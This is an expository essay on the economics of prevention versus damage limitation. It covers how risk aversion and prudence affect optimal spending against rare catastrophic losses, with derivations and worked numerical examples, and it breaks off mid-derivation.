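# Risk aversion, prudence and optimal spending to prevent catastrophic loss

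## Lowering the probability of a loss and limiting its size

The economics of prevention concerns how much a person, firm or government should spend in advance to guard against a possible loss. Economists distinguish two kinds of spending. *Self-protection*, or prevention, lowers the probability of a loss but leaves its size unchanged. Bars on a window make a burglary less likely, but a burglar who gets in takes just as much. *Self-insurance*, or damage limitation, reduces the size of a loss but leaves its probability unchanged. Sprinklers save part of a building in a fire but don't make a fire less likely to start. Many measures do both. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the field by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the example of high-quality brakes, which prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

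Caution affects the two kinds of spending differently. A more cautious person should spend more on limiting damage, under conditions set out below, but may rationally spend less on prevention than a less cautious person who has the same wealth, faces the same danger and agrees about the odds. This can happen because money spent on prevention is gone whether or not the disaster comes, so if it does come, someone who paid for prevention is poorer than someone who did not. The difference matters for AI safety because a safety budget can go towards making a catastrophe less likely or towards limiting the harm from one, and an argument from caution for spending more on limiting harm does not automatically justify spending more on prevention.

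### Expected utility, risk aversion and prudence

Most of the results rest on the theory of *expected utility*, in which a person assigns a number, the utility $u$, to each level of wealth and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars, and their only possession is a ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/4 and $4 otherwise. The ticket's expected utility is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4. A sure $16 also has a utility of 4, so this person would swap the ticket for any sure sum above $16, even though it pays $28 on average.

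*Risk aversion* means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If the same person can choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss between $36 and $64, they take the $50, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 7, which is the utility of $49. The square root rises more and more slowly, so falling from $50 to $36 reduces utility more than rising from $50 to $64 increases it. Such a utility function is concave, with a negative second derivative ($u''<0$).

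Economists call one person *more risk-averse* than another if the first person's utility function is an increasing concave transformation of the second's. For example, the logarithm is such a transformation of the square root, and someone with logarithmic utility values the same coin toss at only $48. *Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) uses an equivalent definition based on behaviour, in which the more risk-averse person puts a lower sure value on every gamble.

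*Prudence* is a separate trait. Suppose a coin toss will leave a person with either $50 or $100. The person must also accept a second coin toss, to win or lose $20, but may choose whether to attach it to the $50 outcome or the $100 outcome. Both choices have the same average, $75, and the same variance. A prudent person attaches the second toss to the $100 outcome, which guarantees at least $50. Attaching it to the $50 outcome would create a one-in-four chance of ending up with $30.

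Under expected utility, prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative ($u'''>0$), which means that the value of an extra dollar falls more and more slowly as wealth rises. Prudence is also called downside risk aversion, a dislike of shifting risk towards low wealth when mean and variance stay the same. Square-root and logarithmic utility both have this property. Someone with quadratic utility is risk-averse but has a third derivative of zero, and so would not care where the second coin toss went. Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen (2017), in *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, illustrate prudence with saving. A prudent person who learns that their future income will carry a new risk, with no change in its average, saves more today because they want more wealth in the period when they will bear the risk.

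### The two-state model

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, set out the model that the later literature built on. A person with wealth $w$ loses $\ell$ in the bad state and nothing in the good state. The person chooses how much to spend, $e$, before learning which state will occur.

If the money goes to prevention, the loss probability $p(e)$ falls as spending rises and the loss stays at $\ell$. The person chooses $e$ to maximise

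$$p(e)\,u(w-e-\ell)+(1-p(e))\,u(w-e).$$

If it goes to damage limitation, $p$ stays fixed and the loss $\ell(e)$ shrinks as spending rises, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The person maximises

$$p\,u(w-e-\ell(e))+(1-p)\,u(w-e).$$

The cost $e$ appears in both states of both expressions because the person pays before knowing what will happen. *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy* (Gill and Ilahi, 2000), a World Bank paper built on this framework, mentions a farmer who builds a grain store against crop failure and has paid for it whether or not the crop fails.

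The two expressions look alike, but spending affects wealth differently in them. A dollar spent on limiting damage lowers wealth in the good state by a dollar. In the bad state it also reduces the loss by $-\ell'(e)$ dollars (the derivative $\ell'$ is negative), so wealth there changes by $-\ell'(e)-1$. If that change is positive, the spending in effect moves money from the good state to the bad one.

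Prevention moves nothing between the states. A person who has chosen the best level of prevention has pushed spending to the point where

$$-p'(e)\,[\,u(w-e)-u(w-e-\ell)\,]=p(e)\,u'(w-e-\ell)+(1-p(e))\,u'(w-e).$$

The left side is the benefit of the last dollar, which is the drop in the probability of loss times the difference in utility between the two states. The right side is its cost, which Ehrlich and Becker, as quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, describe as "the decline in utility due to the decline in both incomes". Prevention lowers income even when the loss occurs, so McGuire and colleagues conclude that spending more to improve one's chances worsens the worst possible outcome, and is in that sense a way of taking risk.

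In a hypothetical example, a household has $100,000 and faces a 1 in 10 chance of a fire that would destroy $60,000 of it. For $2,000, the household can either install sprinklers, which would cut the loss from a fire to $40,000, or replace old wiring, which would cut the chance of a fire to 1 in 15. Each measure lowers the average loss by $2,000, which is what it costs, so average wealth is the same whether the household installs sprinklers, replaces the wiring or does neither.

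| | Wealth without a fire | Wealth after a fire | Chance of a fire | Average wealth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | $100,000 | $40,000 | 1 in 10 | $94,000 | $18,000 |
| Sprinklers | $98,000 | $58,000 | 1 in 10 | $94,000 | $12,000 |
| New wiring | $98,000 | $38,000 | 1 in 15 | $94,000 | about $15,000 |

The sprinklers bring the two outcomes closer together without changing the average. Economists call this a mean-preserving contraction, and every risk-averse person welcomes one. The wiring also lowers the standard deviation, but it leaves the household with $38,000 after a fire instead of $40,000. As Courbage and colleagues recount, Eric Briys and Harris Schlesinger proved in 1990 that when spending pays for itself on average, more damage limitation always produces a mean-preserving contraction, while more prevention produces neither a contraction nor its opposite.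 So risk aversion alone does not determine whether a household should buy the wiring, and a sufficiently cautious household would turn it down.

The same comparison can be made using *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in the probability or size of a loss. A household indifferent to risk would pay $2,000 for either measure. One with logarithmic utility would pay about $3,700 for the sprinklers and about $2,700 for the wiring. Courbage and colleagues report that willingness to pay and optimal spending have the same properties, so results about one generally apply to the other.

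### Why more risk-averse people spend more on damage limitation

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt published the comparison of more and less risk-averse people in 1985. The proof for damage limitation is short, and Courbage and colleagues give it in essentially the following form.

Write $B=w-e-\ell(e)$ for wealth in the bad state and $G=w-e$ for wealth in the good state. A person with utility $u$ spends the amount $e^*$ at which the gain from the last dollar equals its cost:

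$$p\,(-\ell'(e^*)-1)\,u'(B)=(1-p)\,u'(G).$$

Now take a more risk-averse person, with utility $v=k(u)$, where $k$ is increasing and concave. If this second person also spends $e^*$, the effect of one more dollar on their expected utility is

$$p\,(-\ell'(e^*)-1)\,k'(u(B))\,u'(B)-(1-p)\,k'(u(G))\,u'(G).$$

By the first equation, this equals

$$(1-p)\,u'(G)\,[\,k'(u(B))-k'(u(G))\,].$$

The person is poorer in the bad state, so $u(B)<u(G)$. Since $k$ is concave, its slope is steeper at $u(B)$ than at $u(G)$, and the bracket is positive. The more risk-averse person therefore gains from spending more than $e^*$. Expected utility has a single peak, because the utility function is concave and wealth in the bad state is concave in spending, so this person's best choice must lie above $e^*$.

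A dollar spent on limiting damage leaves the person a dollar poorer if no loss occurs and returns more than a dollar if one does. Greater risk aversion raises the weight on money after a loss relative to money without one. The proof assumes nothing about prudence or how likely the loss is.

The same proof does not work for prevention. Replacing $u$ by $k(u)$ changes both the benefit of prevention, which depends on the difference in utility between the two states, and the utility lost by being a dollar poorer in each state. Concavity of $k$ does not determine which change is larger. McGuire and colleagues also show that expected utility can have several local maxima even when each further dollar of prevention lowers the probability of loss by less than the last, so economists usually assume there is only one.

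The result for damage limitation is robust within the two-state model but depends on that model. With many possible losses, a measure may work best against the small ones. If sprinklers can put out a kitchen fire but do nothing against a wildfire, buying them leaves the household poorer by their price in its worst state, the wildfire. Such a measure no longer moves money from better states to worse ones, so a more risk-averse household need not want more of it. Courbage and colleagues point out more generally that the outcome then depends on the technology and the nature of the losses. The result can also fail if the measure might not work when the household needs it.

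Wealth also affects optimal spending. Most economists think that people grow less averse to a gamble of fixed dollar size as they get richer (decreasing absolute risk aversion). Under that assumption, a result by Kangoh Lee, cited by Courbage and colleagues, implies that a richer person spends less on limiting a given monetary loss. Spending on prevention may rise or fall with wealth, because extra wealth lowers both the benefit and the cost of the last dollar spent.

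### Using both at once

A person who can buy both kinds of protection has to divide the money between them. The two tend to displace each other, because limiting the damage is less worthwhile when a loss is less likely, and prevention is less worthwhile when the loss would be smaller. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, prove that the two are substitutes for any given amount of market insurance. They also state a result that Ehrlich had derived with Chang in 1985. When the money is divided in the best way, the last dollar spent on prevention cuts the probability of loss by a larger percentage than the last dollar spent on limiting damage cuts the size of the loss.

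The reason takes only a few lines. A dollar costs the same utility whichever way the person spends it, so at the best division the two last dollars must bring equal benefits:

$$-p'\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]=-p\,\ell'\,u'(B).$$

Here $p'$ is the effect of one more dollar of prevention on the probability of a loss, and $\ell'$ is the effect of one more dollar of damage limitation on the size of the loss. For a risk-averse person, the utility gap $u(G)-u(B)$ is smaller than $\ell\,u'(B)$, because an extra dollar adds less utility the more money the person already has. The equality therefore requires $-p'\ell>-p\,\ell'$, which means that the last dollar of prevention reduces the average loss by more than the last dollar of damage limitation does.

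If two measures cost the same and lower the average loss by the same small amount, a risk-averse person prefers the one that limits the size of a loss to the one that lowers its probability. This is true of every risk-averse person, prudent or not. But it applies only to the last dollar spent, so lowering the probability may still take most of the budget if the first dollars spent on it are very effective.

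### What market insurance changes

*Market insurance* is a contract that moves money from the state without a loss to the state with one, in exchange for a premium. The buyer gives up $\pi$ dollars in the good state for each dollar they receive in the bad state. The contract is actuarially fair (the insurer breaks even on average) if $\pi=p/(1-p)$, which is 1/9 for the household in the example. Full coverage at that price costs $6,000 and leaves the household with $94,000 whether or not there is a fire.

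Market insurance and damage limitation both carry money into the bad state, and Ehrlich and Becker showed that they are substitutes. When the price of insurance rises, people turn to damage limitation. To see how this works, note that damage limitation also has a price, though nobody posts it. The last dollar spent on it gives up one dollar in the good state and adds $-\ell'(e)-1$ dollars in the bad one, so each dollar delivered to the bad state costs

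$$\frac{1}{-\ell'(e)-1}$$

dollars in the good state. Someone who buys some of both keeps spending on damage limitation until this implicit price has risen to $\pi$. A higher $\pi$ therefore means more spending on damage limitation. The utility function does not appear in this condition at all. Two people who both buy insurance at the same price spend the same amount on damage limitation, however different their attitudes to risk, and the more cautious one shows it by buying more insurance. The proof above, in which caution raises damage limitation, thus applies in full to losses for which people do not or cannot buy market insurance.

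Such losses are common. According to a figure cited by Ehrlich and Yin, only 17% of California homeowners had earthquake insurance. They argue that going without can be rational even for risk-averse people when market insurance is expensive compared with what they can achieve on their own.

Rarity, by contrast, favors market insurance. Gill and Ilahi note that the price of market insurance falls as a loss becomes less likely, whereas the implicit price of damage limitation does not. The sprinklers in the example cost the owner $2,000 if there is no fire and add $18,000 if there is one. Each dollar gained in a fire therefore costs 1/9 of a dollar when there is none, the same as with fair insurance. If the chance of a fire were one in a thousand, fair insurance would cost only 1/999 of a dollar, but the sprinklers would still cost 1/9. People who can buy insurance at near-fair prices thus have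 reason to insure against rare, large losses and to cover frequent, small ones, such as dents in a car, from their own resources.

Prevention interacts with insurance in a more complicated way. The familiar concern is *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Kenneth Arrow and Mark Pauly wrote the classic papers on it in the 1960s. The Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation* quotes Joseph Stiglitz's 1983 explanation that the more insurance people have, the less incentive they have to avoid the insured event, "because the less they bear the consequences of their ...". In the two-state model, the benefit of prevention is proportional to the utility gap between the good state and the bad one, and insurance narrows that gap. With full coverage at a fixed premium, the household has $94,000 in either state, so the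 gap is zero and any money spent on wiring only makes the household poorer.

Ehrlich and Becker pointed to a second effect, which works against the first. If the insurer can observe prevention and charges accordingly, a careful buyer pays a lower premium. At a fair price $\pi=p(e)/(1-p(e))$, each dollar of prevention changes the price by $p'(e)/(1-p(e))^2$, which is negative. In the example, an insurer that recognised the new wiring would cut the premium for full coverage from $6,000 to $4,000. The wiring costs $2,000, so the household breaks even. If the wiring cost $1,500, the household would gain $500 in both states.

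Which effect dominates depends largely on what the insurer can observe and is willing to reward. Gill and Ilahi give the example of a lightning rod, which an insurer can easily check. Ehrlich and Yin think such rewards are unlikely in typical health insurance, where premiums reflect the average risk of a large pool rather than each member's diet or exercise. They find a related problem in US hospitals' legal duty to treat emergency patients regardless of ability to pay. For uninsured people, this duty works like free damage limitation and weakens the incentive to pay for their own protection. The Cato Institute takes a more favourable view, arguing that insurance can reduce moral hazard and sometimes solve it. The model supports this view when premiums respond to care, and Stiglitz's view otherwise.

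Insurance can increase spending on prevention if the premium is fair and responds to that spending. A fully insured buyer ends up with $w-e-p(e)\ell$ whether or not the loss occurs, so they do best to spend until the last dollar lowers the average loss by one dollar. A risk-neutral person would spend the same amount. Buying insurance therefore lowers prevention among people who would otherwise have spent more than a risk-neutral person, and raises it among those who would have spent less. Ehrlich and Becker found that the direction depends on the probability of the loss, so some risk-averse people must spend less on prevention than a risk-neutral person when they are uninsured.

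## Why greater risk aversion can reduce spending on prevention

Ehrlich and Becker's result about insurance compares a risk-averse person with a risk-neutral one. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) studied the more general case of two risk-averse people, one more so than the other. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, the working paper behind their 1985 article, showed that the more risk-averse person always spends more on damage limitation but may spend either more or less on prevention.

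### The derivation

Write $G=w-e$ and $B=w-e-\ell$ for wealth without and with a loss. At $e^*$, the best level of prevention for a person with utility $u$, benefit and cost are equal:

$$-p'(e^*)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]=p\,u'(B)+(1-p)\,u'(G).$$

Here $p$ is short for $p(e^*)$, the probability of loss that remains after this spending.

A more risk-averse person has utility $v=k(u)$, with $k$ increasing and concave. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change a person's choices, so $k$ can be scaled and shifted to make the two people's utilities agree in both states, with $k(u(B))=u(B)$ and $k(u(G))=u(G)$. Both people then gain the same utility from ending up in the good state instead of the bad one. The last dollar of prevention therefore has the same benefit for both, and any difference between them must come from its cost.

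If the more risk-averse person also spends $e^*$, the effect of one more dollar on their expected utility is

$$-p'(e^*)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]-p\,k'(u(B))\,u'(B)-(1-p)\,k'(u(G))\,u'(G).$$

Using the first equation to replace the benefit, this becomes

$$p\,u'(B)\,[\,1-k'(u(B))\,]+(1-p)\,u'(G)\,[\,1-k'(u(G))\,].$$

$k$ leaves both utilities unchanged, so its average slope between them is one. Because $k$ is concave, its slope is above one at $u(B)$ and below one at $u(G)$, which makes the bad-state term negative and the good-state term positive. Risk aversion alone doesn't determine the sign of their sum. If the sum is positive, the more risk-averse person spends more than $e^*$, and if it is negative they spend less (assuming, as before, that expected utility has a single peak).

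A more risk-averse person minds paying for prevention more if the loss happens anyway, because a dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. They mind it less if no loss occurs, because a dollar is worth less to them when they are rich. Overall, giving up a dollar for prevention can matter more or less to them than to a less risk-averse person, depending on how likely they are to suffer the loss despite paying.

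Greater risk aversion has an ambiguous effect on prevention spending because people pay for prevention even when the loss occurs. In 2009, Liu, Rettenmaier and Saving analysed contingency fees, which a lawyer collects only if the client wins. Suppose a client can improve the chance of winning by agreeing to a higher fee. A client who loses pays nothing, so the bad-state term disappears from the sum and only the positive good-state term remains. A more risk-averse client therefore always agrees to a higher fee.

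Some measures, such as good brakes, lower both the probability of a loss and its size. Courbage and colleagues report a 1998 result by Kangoh Lee that more risk-averse people spend more on such a measure if the last dollar reduces the loss by more than a dollar, because that dollar then leaves them better off even if the loss occurs. Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999) showed more generally that the effect of greater risk aversion on spending depends on how effort changes the *net* loss, meaning the damage plus the cost of the effort. Pure prevention lowers only the probability, so if the loss occurs, the net loss is larger by the full amount spent.

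### What prevention does to the distribution of wealth

Briys and Schlesinger (1990) explain the ambiguity by looking at the whole distribution of wealth. When prevention pays for itself on average, it spreads outcomes further apart at low levels of wealth and brings them closer together at higher levels.

The household that can replace its wiring for $2,000 shows both effects. One way to measure risk is the average shortfall below a target, counting the shortfall as zero whenever wealth exceeds the target. With a target of $40,000, the household has no shortfall if it keeps the old wiring, because its wealth never falls below $40,000. With new wiring, it has a 1 in 15 chance of falling $2,000 short, which makes the average shortfall $133. With a target of $90,000, new wiring reduces the average shortfall from $5,000 to about $3,500. The average shortfall is the same with old or new wiring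 when the target is $44,000.

Every risk-averse person dislikes falling short of a target, but people differ in how much weight they give to low and high targets. A household that cares mainly about avoiding the very lowest outcomes is better off keeping the old wiring.

To say how cautious such a household would have to be, one needs a scale. Economists often use the power utility function

$$u(w)=\frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

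with the logarithm taking its place at $\gamma=1$. The parameter $\gamma$ is called *relative risk aversion*, and a person with $\gamma=0$ is indifferent to risk. As a guide to what the numbers mean, someone facing a coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000 would accept a sure $71,000 instead if their $\gamma$ is 1, $67,000 if it is 2, $61,000 if it is 4 and $54,000 if it is 10. Peter (2022), in *When is safety a normal good?*, reviews estimates of $\gamma$. Christian Gollier considers values from 1 to 4 reasonable, and most of the estimates that Meyer and Meyer put on a common footing lie between 1 and 5. Laboratory experiments often find lower values.

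On this scale, the household's willingness to pay for the wiring rises from $2,000 at $\gamma=0$ to a peak of about $4,000 at a $\gamma$ slightly above 3. It then declines, falling below the $2,000 price when $\gamma$ is about 9. So only an unusually cautious household would refuse the wiring, but even among households with ordinary attitudes to risk, the more cautious may be willing to pay less for it.

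### The probability threshold

The sum in the derivation weights its negative term by $p$ and its positive term by $1-p$. It is therefore positive when a loss is very unlikely, negative when a loss is almost certain, and zero at exactly one probability in between. Writing $v'$ for the more risk-averse person's marginal utility, after the same scaling as before, this *probability threshold* is

$$\hat p=\frac{u'(G)-v'(G)}{[\,u'(G)-v'(G)\,]+[\,v'(B)-u'(B)\,]}.$$

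The more risk-averse person spends more on prevention if the less risk-averse person's chosen spending leaves the probability of loss below $\hat p$, and less if it leaves the probability above $\hat p$. Economists usually cite Jullien and colleagues for this result. They introduced their problem by asking whether more risk-averse drivers should be expected to drive more cautiously, and the result implies that they should if accidents are rare enough.

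McGuire and colleagues had published essentially the same threshold in 1991. To interpret it, they compare a homeowner who installs a lightning rod with an aspiring model who pays a photographer for a lavish portfolio. Both spend money to improve their chances. The homeowner will probably be fine anyway, and paying to remove a small chance of disaster resembles buying insurance. The portfolio is more like a lottery ticket, because the aspiring model will probably fail anyway and is paying for a small chance of success. More risk-averse people buy more insurance and fewer lottery tickets. The threshold marks the point where spending on prevention stops resembling insurance and starts resembling a lottery ticket.

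The simplest case is quadratic utility, for which Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that the threshold is exactly one half. Marginal utility then falls linearly as wealth rises. After scaling, the more risk-averse person's marginal utility exceeds the other's in the bad state by exactly as much as it falls short in the good state, so the two brackets in the denominator are equal. The threshold also makes intuitive sense, because a person with quadratic utility cares only about the mean and variance of wealth, and the variance, $p(1-p)\ell^2$, is largest when $p$ is one half. Lowering $p$ reduces the variance if $p$ is already below one half, but increases it if $p$ is falling towards one half from above.

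For small losses, one half is a good approximation to the threshold probability whatever the utility function. Courbage and colleagues cite a similar result for willingness to pay, which rises with risk aversion when the loss is small and its probability is below one half. For large losses, such as disasters, the threshold can be far lower. The results for small losses may be why it seems natural that more cautious people should pay more to prevent unlikely disasters.

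### Why the threshold is hard to use

The threshold $\hat p$ depends on both people's marginal utilities, so it differs from one pair of people to another even when the danger is the same.

Suppose someone with $\gamma=1$ has chosen a level of prevention that leaves a 2% chance of loss, and that their wealth will be 100 without the loss and 10 with it. A more risk-averse person facing the same danger would spend more than the first person if the 2% chance is below a threshold that depends on their own $\gamma$, and less if it is above. The threshold is about 4.6% for someone with $\gamma=2$, who would therefore spend more, and about 1.7% for someone with $\gamma=4$, who would spend less.

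This also happens with utility functions other than power utility. McGuire and colleagues prove that, apart from irregular cases, if a level of prevention is best for one risk-averse person, one can construct two other people, both more risk-averse, for whom it is too low and too high respectively. They conclude that nobody can classify a purchase of prevention as insurance or gambling without specifying whose choices they are comparing. The exceptions are purchases that achieve complete safety and purchases that give up a certain outcome for an uncertain one.

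A second difficulty is that the relevant probability is the one that remains after the less risk-averse person has chosen how much to spend. It depends on that person's preferences and on how effective prevention is, so an outsider can't determine it from the danger alone. A fire risk of 10% before any spending might be 9% or 1% afterwards. The threshold for small adjustments also doesn't settle a choice between two very different levels of spending, such as whether to build a sea wall or not. McGuire and colleagues derive two critical probabilities for that choice, one for each level, and these also depend on both utility functions.

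Peter imagines a snarky economist who calls threshold results "just a complicated way of saying 'it depends'" unless someone can say how large the threshold is. The complaint is fair, because the 1999 result shows that a threshold exists for every pair of people but doesn't give a policymaker a number to compare with the probability of a flood or a pandemic. In a later survey of the model, Peter (2025) still calls clear predictions notoriously difficult to derive, even with only two possible outcomes.

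### No general ranking of people by caution

Sweeney and Beard (1992), in *Self-Protection in the Expected-Utility-of-Wealth Model*, tried to avoid thresholds by defining caution directly in terms of prevention. For a given initial wealth and size of loss, they called one person more cautious than another if the first would spend more on prevention under every relationship between spending and the probability of loss in a broad class. They proved that this definition cannot rank any two people who maximise expected utility, because each would spend more than the other under some such relationship.

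Suppose two people each have wealth of 100 and could lose 90. One has $\gamma=1$ and the other has $\gamma=4$.

In the first offer, the loss is certain unless they act, and paying 1 gives them a 10% chance of escaping it. If they don't pay, they keep 10 for sure. The person with $\gamma=1$ values the gamble as much as a sure 11.4, so they pay. The person with $\gamma=4$ values it at only 9.3, because they would most likely end up with 9, so they refuse.

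In the second offer, the loss has a probability of 2%, and paying 20 eliminates the danger. The person with $\gamma=1$ would pay at most 4.5 and so refuses, while the person with $\gamma=4$ would pay up to 63.7 and accepts.

The more risk-averse person chooses certainty both times, which means not paying in the first offer and paying in the second. McGuire and colleagues use the same two extremes to prove that either of two people can be made to spend more than the other. If a less risk-averse person picks a riskless option, every more risk-averse person with the same choices does too. Real prevention seldom provides complete safety, but people would make the same choices if the offers were close enough to these two.

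Sweeney and Beard's theorem limits what we can infer from behaviour. A homeowner may spend more than a neighbour on preventing burglary and less on preventing floods because the two technologies differ in how much risk they leave behind, not because the homeowner is inconsistent or holds unusual beliefs about either danger. Similarly, a government's low spending on preventing some catastrophe is not evidence that it is indifferent to risk.

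### A 2% chance of losing almost everything

The thresholds matter most when a loss is improbable but very large. In a hypothetical case, a person with wealth of 100 faces a 2% chance of losing 90. Option A, prevention, halves the probability to 1%. Option B, damage limitation, halves the loss to 45. Each lowers the average loss by 0.9, so a risk-neutral person would pay up to 0.9 for either. The table shows the calculated maximum that people with different degrees of risk aversion would pay for each option if it were the only one on offer.

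| | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: halve the probability | 0.90 | 2.07 | 3.51 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| Option B: halve the loss | 0.90 | 3.30 | 13.4 | 44.1 | 45.0 |

Willingness to pay for option B rises throughout. It approaches 45 because a person who pays 45 and then loses another 45 is left with 10, the same as after the original loss. Paying more would leave the person with less than 10 if the loss occurred.

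Willingness to pay for option A peaks at a $\gamma$ of about 2 and then falls. A person with $\gamma=10$ would pay less for it than a risk-neutral person, although the danger has a probability of only 2%. The person with $\gamma=4$ would give up 63.7 to remove the danger completely but only 2.05 to halve it.

The reversal comes from how much expected utility people give up when they pay for prevention. If everyone's utility is scaled so that the difference between having 10 and having 100 equals one, a small cut in the probability of loss raises everyone's expected utility by the same amount. People then differ only in how much expected utility they give up by paying. For the first unit of money, this amount is 0.0111 at $\gamma=0$, 0.0051 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.0033 at $\gamma=2$. It falls because a unit of money matters less to more risk-averse people when they still have 100. By $\gamma=2$,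 however, two thirds of it comes from the 2% chance of having to do without the money after the loss. The good-state part has little further to fall, while the bad-state part keeps growing, so the total rises to 0.0060 at $\gamma=4$ and 0.0180 at $\gamma=10$.

This result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the same person faced a 2% chance of losing 20 instead of 90, willingness to pay to halve that probability would rise from 0.20 at $\gamma=0$ to 0.31 at $\gamma=4$ and 0.64 at $\gamma=10$. It would start to fall only when $\gamma$ reached around 25, far above the usual estimates. When people with $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=4$ are compared, the threshold probability is about 37% for a loss of 20 and about 0.6% for a loss of 90.

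A larger loss can even reduce what the same person would pay for prevention. With $\gamma=4$, a person would pay 3.83 to halve a 2% chance of losing 80, but only 2.05 if the loss were 90. Peter shows that, in general, a larger loss increases optimal spending on prevention only if the last dollar spent reduces the probability of loss by a larger proportion than the person's absolute risk aversion after the loss. With power utility, absolute risk aversion is $\gamma$ divided by wealth, so it grows without limit as wealth after the loss approaches zero. Someone whom the loss would leave with almost nothing has a strong reason to keep what little would remain. That reason depends on money still being useful after the loss, which it would not be after extinction.

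With power utility, becoming poorer makes a person more averse to a loss of fixed size, so whether poorer people spend more on prevention is close to the question of whether more risk-averse people do. Sweeney and Beard showed in another article that the effect of wealth also depends on a probability threshold, and Peter calculated its size. For power utility, the threshold is always below one half, and it falls towards zero as the loss approaches total wealth or as $\gamma$ rises. When $\gamma$ is about 1.3, the threshold is close to half the share of wealth that would remain after the loss. If the loss takes 90% of wealth, Peter's formula gives a threshold of about 1% at $\gamma=2$ and about 0.03% at $\gamma=4$.

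For less extreme losses, the intuitive answer usually holds. Even with a $\gamma$ of 5, Peter finds that poorer people spend more than richer ones on preventing a loss that has at most a 10% chance and takes less than 42% of wealth. If the chance is at most 1%, this holds for losses of up to 67% of wealth. Most accidents that households and firms guard against are probably of this kind. Peter regards this result as a puzzle, because one would expect richer households to spend more on safety. Peter suggests that they do so because they own more that can be lost.

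Suppose one person is more risk-averse than another, more prudent, and so on through all the higher derivatives of utility, which is a stronger difference than usual. This more cautious person spends less on prevention when the loss probability is above one half, but either person may spend more when it is below. Courbage and colleagues describe a result by Dachraoui and co-authors in which one half separates the two cases, and this can be misread as meaning that the more cautious person always spends more below one half. Two people with power utility and different values of $\gamma$ differ in this stronger sense, yet at a loss probability of 2% the one with $\gamma=4$ pays less for option A than the one with $\gamma=2$. For such people, one half can therefore only be an upper limit on the probability at which the more cautious person starts to spend less.

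When the loss is rarer, the reversal still occurs, but at a higher degree of risk aversion. If the chance of losing 90 is 1 in 1,000, people would pay 0.43 to halve it at $\gamma=2$, 1.90 at $\gamma=4$ and 0.74 at $\gamma=10$. The last figure is the same as for a 2% chance, because at $\gamma=10$ the worst outcome dominates the calculation so completely that only the proportional cut in its probability matters, and that is one half in both cases. A low probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a more cautious person would pay more for prevention, because a sufficiently cautious person pays less when the loss would take nearly everything.

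## How prudence affects prevention

Economists usually measure the strength of prudence by *absolute prudence*, $-u'''/u''$, which equals $(\gamma+1)/w$ for power utility. Someone with a higher $\gamma$ is therefore both more risk-averse and more prudent, and either trait could explain why very cautious people pay less for prevention. Most economists who have tried to separate the two traits attribute the reversal to prudence. They are right for likely losses, but for rare ones the answer depends on how one defines a change in prudence with risk aversion held fixed.

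### A payment that only prudent people refuse

In an example Peter constructed, a person with wealth of 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. Risk aversion alone gives the person no reason to prefer paying or not paying.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 200 (35%) | 100 (65%) | 135 | 47.7 | +0.63 |
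| Pay 30 | 170 (65%) | 70 (35%) | 135 | 47.7 | −0.63 |

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the unusual outcome is good and negative when it is bad. Here the payment changes the sign of the skewness but not the mean or variance.

To see who would pay, write $\bar u'(a,b)$ for average marginal utility between wealth levels $a$ and $b$. Rearranging the two expected utilities shows that paying changes expected utility by

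$$21\left[\bar u'(100,170)-\tfrac12\,\bar u'(70,100)-\tfrac12\,\bar u'(170,200)\right].$$

The middle range is centred on 135, and so are the two outer ranges taken together. If marginal utility is linear, as with quadratic utility, the bracket is therefore zero and the person is indifferent. A prudent person's marginal utility is convex ($u'''>0$), so its average is higher over the outer ranges than over the middle one. The bracket is then negative and the person refuses. If $u'''$ is negative, the person accepts.

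With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 127.5 if the person doesn't pay for the reduction, and 124.6 if they pay 30 for it. This person would pay at most 27.4, whereas a risk-neutral person would pay 30. Someone with the utility function $120{,}000w-w^3$ is also risk-averse up to a wealth of 200, but the function's third derivative is negative, and this person would willingly pay 30.

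Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, connect such payments to the definition of prudence, using a pair of lotteries that Mao published in 1970. The first coin toss now leaves a person with 2 or 1, and the person again chooses which outcome to attach a second toss to. The second toss wins or loses 1. Attaching it to the 2 gives them 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. Attaching it to the 1 gives them 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Switching from the first arrangement to the second is the same as paying 1 to cut the probability of losing 2 from 3/4 to 1/4. In this case, buying prevention means attaching the extra risk to the worse outcome, which a prudent person by definition avoids.

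### Prudent people compared with a risk-neutral person

*The impact of prudence on optimal prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005) extended the argument to people who choose how much to spend, using a risk-neutral person's spending as the benchmark. The proof below follows *Who should exert more effort* (Peter, 2020).

A risk-neutral person spends the amount $e_n$ at which the last dollar lowers the average loss by one dollar, so $-p'(e_n)\,\ell=1$. Call the remaining probability of loss $p_n$, and let $G$ and $B$ be wealth without and with the loss at that level of spending. For a person with utility $u$, the benefit of the last dollar is then $[u(G)-u(B)]/\ell$. Since $G$ and $B$ are $\ell$ apart, this is simply average marginal utility between them, $\bar u'$. The cost is $p_n u'(B)+(1-p_n)u'(G)$, as before. Benefit minus cost can be written as

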